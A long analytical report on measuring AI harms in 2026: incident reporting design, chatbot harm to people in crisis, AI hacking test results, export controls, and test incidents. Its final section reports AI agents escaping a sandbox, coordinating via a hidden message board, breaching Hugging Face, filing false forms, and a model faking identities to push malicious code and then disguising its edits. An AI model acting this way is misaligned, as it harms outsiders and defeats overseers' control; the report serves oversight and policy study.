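Measuring a rate of harm requires a denominator, the amount of use against which harms are counted. In aviation, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's explanation of what it accepts. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile. The denominator could be conversations, users or hours, and the right choice probably depends on the harm.

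The OECD offers a partial substitute by dividing its count of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI-related news events. This proportion has fallen, but it would also fall if reporters wrote more about AI companies' share prices, even if people were no safer.

A survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to a real rate because it has a known number of respondents. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents were concentrated in the same proportion of firms. The survey does not measure harm to consumers who use chatbots at home. The true rate of that harm could be rising faster than the count of recorded incidents, since many people never tell a journalist or a lawyer what happened.

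### Designing an official reporting system

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes that governments collect reports of AI harms directly, using the system medicine has for harms that appear after a product goes on sale. It argues that testing is limited because the most serious risks often emerge only after release, when companies hold most of the information. The brief compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to track or report harms systematically, so policymakers noticed little until there was a crisis over mental health.

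*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a longer paper by the same group (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues), lists what the designers of such a system have to specify: which events count, what a report contains, who files it, how soon, who sees it, and which penalties or protections apply.

The design of an incident reporting system depends largely on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between learning from past failures and holding companies responsible for them. Few systems do both, because the two goals require conflicting designs. An engineer will hesitate to report a mistake voluntarily to an agency that can fine the company for it. A government that wants both may need two systems, such as a voluntary channel for industry and another through which the public can trigger audits.

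Aviation again gives a sense of who could report incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration receives reports of around 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come through one central system, and the rest come through at least ten others. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7%. The agency runs eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

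Knowledge of chatbot harms is scattered. OpenAI held Raine's conversations, but his family found the chat logs only after his death. An incident report would have depended on OpenAI learning of his death if only companies could file one, or on his parents getting into his account if only families could. A reporting system for chatbots therefore needs reports from both companies and families, and a way to match them. Reports from doctors and coroners would also help.

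Gailmard and colleagues recommend that reporting at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for milder ones. Broad or vague duties can discourage participation or leave an agency with too many poor-quality reports. This approach is sensible for a new system, but it suits chatbots less well. A death might meet the threshold for mandatory reporting when the months of conversation before it would not, so the agency would have to rely on a company that may be facing a lawsuit to report those conversations voluntarily. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rule covers illegal content, not injury, and other jurisdictions have since adopted different legal definitions.

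People who report incidents can give their names openly, give them only to the agency, or stay anonymous. Anonymity may bring in employees who would otherwise stay silent, but investigators cannot easily go back to them with questions. Confidential reporting avoids that problem if people trust the agency to keep their names from their employer.

Independent databases are a poor substitute for all this. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and neither companies nor governments have committed to it. Its editors can record that a safeguard allegedly failed in Raine's case, but they cannot find out which one, or how many similar conversations ended with the user getting help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* examined nine safety-critical industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

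### Chatbots and people in crisis

Nine of the 109 records that Atherton described concern chatbots and personal or self-harm risks, compared with 22 on scams that use synthetic media. The total counts each record equally, though one of the nine covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT romanticised suicide to a Colorado man before he died, and another covers a Tencent chatbot that insulted a user who wanted help with code.

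The companies' own figures are on a different scale. In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users may show signs of a severe mental health crisis in a typical week, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure.

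ChatGPT did not necessarily harm those half a million people. Some would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know what happened to them afterwards and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which is roughly the potential to distort what a user believes, values or does. They found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

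Lawsuits provide details that these percentages lack, though at first only from the plaintiffs' side. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, encouraged him to withdraw from others and drafted a note. In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before he died. OpenAI at first offered condolences and promised new safety measures, including parental controls. In court that November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. More families have sued since. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT validated a woman's suicidal thoughts and failed to flag or end the conversations.

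Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Their complaints cover delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all companies. Unlike incident databases, litigation can force a company to hand over internal records.

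Published safety tests had mostly covered other harms. Stanford HAI checked which of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks developers had reported for seven leading models, most of them from late 2025. The benchmarks covered areas such as bias, factual accuracy, hacking and whether a model could persuade someone to pay it. None was designed to test how a model responds to a distressed person over months of conversation, and most developers had reported few or no results even on these nine. Developers also run private tests, so the gap may be smaller than published results suggest. But Stanford HAI found that most safety frameworks leave out harms that arise from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, because they were designed to address false or toxic answers.

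A model can give a reasonable answer to each message and still do harm over time. In the OECD's monitor, several news reports about Raine's death describe safeguards that failed in long conversations, a problem that a single-question test would miss. Researchers have begun to build better tools, such as INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark that uses 368 prompts to see whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. The four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries, for example by agreeing with users when they shouldn't have or by drawing them away from other people. But INTIMA doesn't measure how this behaviour affects someone who is already ill.

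The public record therefore began with a lawsuit by Raine's family. Reporters covered the lawsuit, the databases indexed their articles, and OpenAI published its estimate two months later. The eight attorneys general sued 18 months after Raine died. OpenAI had the conversations throughout, but no US agency was routinely collecting that kind of data from it.

### Standing harm and tolerance levels

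A legal duty to report incidents might not have changed this much. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten cases to find out whether reporting rules would catch the events they are meant to catch. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether it could be reversed. A few events, such as the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one, trigger escalation before any harm occurs.

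Five cases ended in escalation, two in a lower-level alert and three in no action. The case of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh led to an alert. One of the cases that led to no action involved a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker beforehand, and the company allegedly did not tell the police. The criteria exclude events that AI did not cause, which is logical, but a government would surely want to hear about a developer's failure to pass on a warning.

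The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well for psychological harm, and Gomez and colleagues trace the trouble to three layers, each of which depends on the one before:

- **Data:** what anyone can actually observe, and who can observe it.
- **Definitions:** what counts as an incident, and how to categorise and score the harm.
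- **Trigger logic:** the thresholds and rules that turn a score into a report.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for instance, has no agreed measure, so assessors cannot score it or tell whether it has crossed a legal threshold, however carefully legislators draft one. Incident data is also incomplete, because developers can see a worrying conversation but usually not what the user does next, while families and hospitals see the injury but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should therefore be compulsory, since developers have the best view of early warnings and the least incentive to share them.

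Rules built around single events can miss many small harms with a common cause. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but together they reach four or five. The remedy is to assess related incidents as a group, as EU law already requires financial firms to do when several IT failures share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in California's frontier AI law or the EU AI Act.

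Grouping is not enough for standing harm, which has no beginning or end. If a chatbot is making some of its users worse every week in every country, the harm always meets the test for spreading across borders. A regulator could treat the harm as a permanent emergency, which officials would soon stop paying attention to, or it could decide that nothing new has happened and never act.

The team did escalate the case of ChatGPT users in crisis under its own framework, but only after treating them all as one cluster. Even then, the severity scale only weakly supported escalation, because the harm reached level three in several categories but level four, the usual threshold, in none, and the scale has no rule for adding categories together. The decision depended largely on the assessors' judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently. Ten cases are also too few to establish how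 often such rules fail.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring standing harm with methods from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so they track losses against a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For chatbots, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would trigger escalation.

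Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot each week and 0.07% of them, or 490,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. A regulator might set the tolerance at 0.08%, so the developer would have to report when the number passed 560,000. If that happened days after a model update and the user base had barely changed, the update would be an obvious possible cause. Such reporting would be useful because developers change their models often. According to one news report filed under Incident 1192, OpenAI in effect turned a dial in 2025 and unintentionally destabilised some users.

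A rate can stay the same while the number of people affected grows. If the same chatbot grew to a billion users and the share stayed at 0.07%, 700,000 people a week would show these signs without triggering an alert. A tolerance also treats the starting level as normal, even if the product was already doing harm when measurement began. Gomez and colleagues allow for fixed thresholds in particular categories of harm, which would help, but someone still has to make the political choice of how much harm is acceptable, and at present developers make it by default.

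Developers and regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm, as banks did before they could monitor operational losses in a comparable way. Developers would then have to measure those harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they have so far. No one could set a sensible tolerance for harm until both steps were done. Agreement on categories is still some way off. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a crisis and Anthropic counts conversations that might distort someone's judgement, so a regulator with both sets of figures could not tell which company's chatbot was doing more harm.

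## AI hacking ability in tests and in real attacks

Hacking is easier to test for and count than psychological harm from chatbots. Testers can run a model on a practice network and record how far it gets, and security agencies, software companies and victims were recording break-ins long before AI was involved. Test scores rose steeply from April 2026, but officials did not see a matching rise in attacks until that autumn.

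### The tests, from Mythos to Zero Energy

AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, mainly in two formats. A capture-the-flag challenge is a single puzzle in which the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden item. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover if a step fails. Ranges are closer to real attacks, which can take skilled people days or weeks.

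In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

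AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The test range had no security staff to fight back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended target. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, concluded that it was too early to judge the threat Anthropic had described.

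That was fair in April, but the results soon improved. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, so part of that improvement may be luck. The new version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the ranges too, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

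People disagreed about whether this was a break with the past. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the new abilities extraordinary but "on trend". AISI found that they exceeded its earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The trend itself is fast enough to cause concern. METR, a non-profit that tracks AI performance, estimates that ability in software engineering has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold each year.

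AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route left by the designers for models to find.

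AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

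The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

The range was also easier than a real target in some ways. Nobody was monitoring its automated defences, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search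 but fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models may be able to do more than this range could measure.

Some press coverage compared the fastest run, which took just over five hours to attack the test network, with the five months AISI had spent building it. These are different tasks, and nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same network.

The result did support OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in that category and released it anyway on 17 November, with safeguards in place. AISI had switched those safeguards off for its test.

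### Who restricted access, and on what evidence

Developers set the first limits. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, a US executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies and the government to cooperate on releases. Ten days later, the government began using compulsion.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

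The letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). A tip from a US company seems to have prompted the letter. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, writes that the company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards. The high test scores made such a bypass worrying but did not show that one existed.

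Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the evidence. The company said the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that defeated all of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not weigh the two accounts.

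The legal basis was also new. The letter treated remote access to a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. That same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of vetted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the Anthropic controls, Lutnick withdrew them altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

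The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but it initially had no exemption for allies. The OECD reported that South Korean government bodies and companies were using Anthropic's technology for cyber defence through Project Glasswing, and that the order disrupted this work and prompted calls for the country to develop its own AI. The exemption of 26 June would not have helped them much, since Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Read literally, the order also covered the British officials who had helped test Fable.

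It could not reach models from other countries either. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the best models. (CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has since become CAISSI.) But according to The Decoder, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

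### What security agencies told organisations to do

Advice to potential victims followed more directly from the test results than the export controls did. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking and defence within months. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC issued new advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

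The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It also cautioned that the result was no proof that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation. It told organisations to do three things:

- disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet;
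- install security updates within hours, not days;
- replace old systems that nobody can update or monitor.

It added that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that open models would probably reach comparable ability during 2027. This advice was useful even though the test used a model without safeguards, because it was about preparing for models that nobody can safeguard. But it came two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and 18 days after AISI finished testing that model.

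Defenders can use the same abilities. In a two-week trial, the AI Security Institute had frontier models search its own cloud systems for configuration errors and fixed several real problems. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### The record of flaws and attacks

The largest figures collected after deployment count software flaws, not harm to people. By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also credits language models (Krebs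 on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

It is good when companies find and fix flaws, so the concern is how many flaws attackers exploit. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, much as before. If that share has held, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of last year's total is fewer than 700. The share may also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in October or November. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage, since one flaw can affect a single company or thousands.

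In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. They reportedly used one such tool in a breach at the European Commission in October.

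AI had made these attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers used. Its staff thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen, and that the current tools were noisy and easy to detect.

Burnham said November brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, which would be more than six times the monthly average for those six months. The Straits Times does not give the counts, so the comparison could describe a dozen cases or several thousand. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry, which had forced services offline the week before. He did not explain in his reported remarks what the AI did, so it is impossible to tell whether the attack would have failed without it.

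AI's role in the year's most expensive case is better documented but still open to dispute. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argues that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. A database might record the theft as an AI incident, but the theft provides little support for AISI's warning about models that carry out whole attacks by themselves.

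### Were the warnings wrong?

Attacks did not surge over the summer after testers began issuing warnings in April, and when they rose in the autumn they exploited familiar weaknesses. This is weak evidence that the warnings were a false alarm, because in April AISI claimed only that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks is close to that, since most hit organisations that had neglected basic security. AISI has also tended to underestimate AI's abilities, and has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. The broader Five Eyes warning of a transformation within months looks more doubtful, though it was less than six months old at the start of December.

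The precautions may have worked. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public, software makers fixed flaws at record rates, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own test attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker would still have an even chance of success within eight independent tries, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker may not get that many. The NCSC found that attackers rely on open models and illegal resellers, which suggests that the main products have become harder to misuse. The export controls probably contributed little, because they lasted 18 days and also took the models away from defenders.

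The remaining possibility is that the harm was delayed or was not attributed to AI. The dates suggest a delay. Mythos Preview appeared in April and open models trail by four to seven months, so open models at a similar level would be expected between August and November. The NCSC saw attacks begin to rise in September. But the AI Security Institute warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. Attacks may instead have risen because the attackers' tools became easier to use. Victims can see what an intruder did but rarely which software chose the next step, so investigators could also have missed AI's role over the summer and begun looking for it in the autumn.

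The delay explanation fits the dates best so far, and it is compatible with useful precautions, since a limit on access that holds for six months is a delay. The false-alarm reading was reasonable in September and is much weaker now. Better data could separate the three:

| Evidence needed | If the warnings were too strong | If precautions worked | If harm was delayed or unattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
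| AI's share of all break-ins, with the same forensic checks in every case | Stays low even as open models improve | Stays low while access limits and fast fixes hold | Rises as open models improve, or proves higher in old cases on re-examination |
| Which models attackers used, and what they tried first | Strong models, with little gain in success | Weaker models, after refusals from stronger ones | Newly released open models |
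| Break-ins at organisations that fix flaws quickly, compared with similar slow ones | Little change in the gap between them | Quick organisations suffer far fewer | The gap widens after each strong open release |

As with chatbot harms, different bodies hold different parts of these data. Developers know which requests their models refused and which accounts they closed, and the NCSC knows about the break-ins that British victims report. To match the two, developers would have to share records of suspected attackers, and investigators would have to record the damage and, whenever they can identify it, the model used.

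The total number of attacks matters as much as AI's share of them. If AI-assisted cases rise sixfold while total break-ins stay level, criminals may only have switched to AI tools, or investigators may have started labelling more cases as AI-assisted. If both rise together, AI is probably adding to the harm. Officials could test this when the open models that the NCSC forecasts for 2027 arrive, provided they start publishing monthly counts of all serious break-ins, with and without AI, before then.

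## Breaches by AI agents under test in 2026

Some of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. AI agents that developers or AISI were still evaluating got into outside companies' systems, tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and sent false forms to a government department and a police force.

These events affected outsiders before deployment, so they do not fit a division of monitoring into stages before and after deployment. OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible for most of the largest breach, so that model would never have reached the downstream stage.

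### The Hugging Face breach

The largest breach began in ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs, and, like AISI, it switches off some existing safeguards during them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale. The research model, which did most of the damage, had been trained by OpenAI to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

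OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from the rest of its systems. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this became their way out. The first signs of trouble came two months before the breach:

- 8 May: During training, an agent received a task that it could not complete without the internet. It tried to get out through the package service and failed.
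- 12–13 May: Agents began leaving notes for one another in the service, at first to ask for a missing file. The notes grew into a shared message board.
- 26 May: Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 26–27 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
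- 4–7 July: The agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI found that they had controlled it, took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew of and told the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- 8–10 July: Agents got out through another flaw and collected Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online.
- 11–13 July: Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them and downloaded four private code repositories.
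- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: An alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation.
- 20 July: Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and blocked the test from running.
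- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended result of agents trying to solve the test. Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, and broke in to look for it.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI, which was running the test. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and that people speculated for days about an "external AI agent" before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident only when they compared stolen credentials.

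Better detection alone might not have prevented the breach. By 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems, responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, and they knew which test was causing this. In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

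The agents' campaign lasted about four and a half days, and investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to Dubach, who cites Hugging Face's timeline. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also used an account on another company's service and got into an application run by a customer of the cloud firm Modal.

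By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, reviewed how the models had behaved. In Congress, two representatives had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. The bill named the breach as an example.

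### One disclosure leads to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own cyber tests. It found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests with Anthropic, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

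That review missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a batch of runs that its search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the wider scan found nothing else as severe.

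Later that month Anthropic discovered milder cases. One of its models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents sent them after practice environments failed to load. The department processed none of them, and an official said the agents had not hacked its systems.

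On 18 July an Anthropic model made another false submission, a tip about an unsolved murder, through a Philadelphia police website, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted any officers. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and contacted the State Department the next day.

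Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, places these cases in a wider group in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw or got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the earlier intrusions and says their real-world impact was minimal. That seems fair for the 20 unprocessed forms, but less so for the false murder tip, which could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

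### AISI's own test

AISI also had an incident in late July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents used the route that AISI had opened, so this was not a sandbox escape.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project hosted on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It told the maintainer, "I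 don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The maintainer refused the code.

AISI's security team noticed the agents' activity on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

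The test was partly to blame in some runs, because a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately and still targeted outsiders.

In October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). AISI (2026) treated the alignment failure as a separate problem from the test's weak security, because companies increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part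 of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

### How long discovery took

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the event. When only the month is known, the delay is a range or an estimate.

| Event in 2026 | Tester detected it | Tester told those affected | Public learned of the tester's role |
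|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's live systems, 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system, January | August (about 7 months) | By 9 September (up to 8 months) | 9 September (about 8 months) |
| First visa application, May | Late September (4–5 months) | 8 October (4–5 months) | 9 October (4–5 months) |
| 19 more visa applications, August | Late September (3–9 weeks) | 8 October (5–10 weeks) | 9 October (6–10 weeks) |
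| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Late September (over 2 months) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
| Agents act against outsiders in AISI's test, 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | By 4 August (within 10 days) | 4 August (10 days) |

More than two months passed before Anthropic discovered the police tip, and Anthropic then took about two weeks to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten the first delay.

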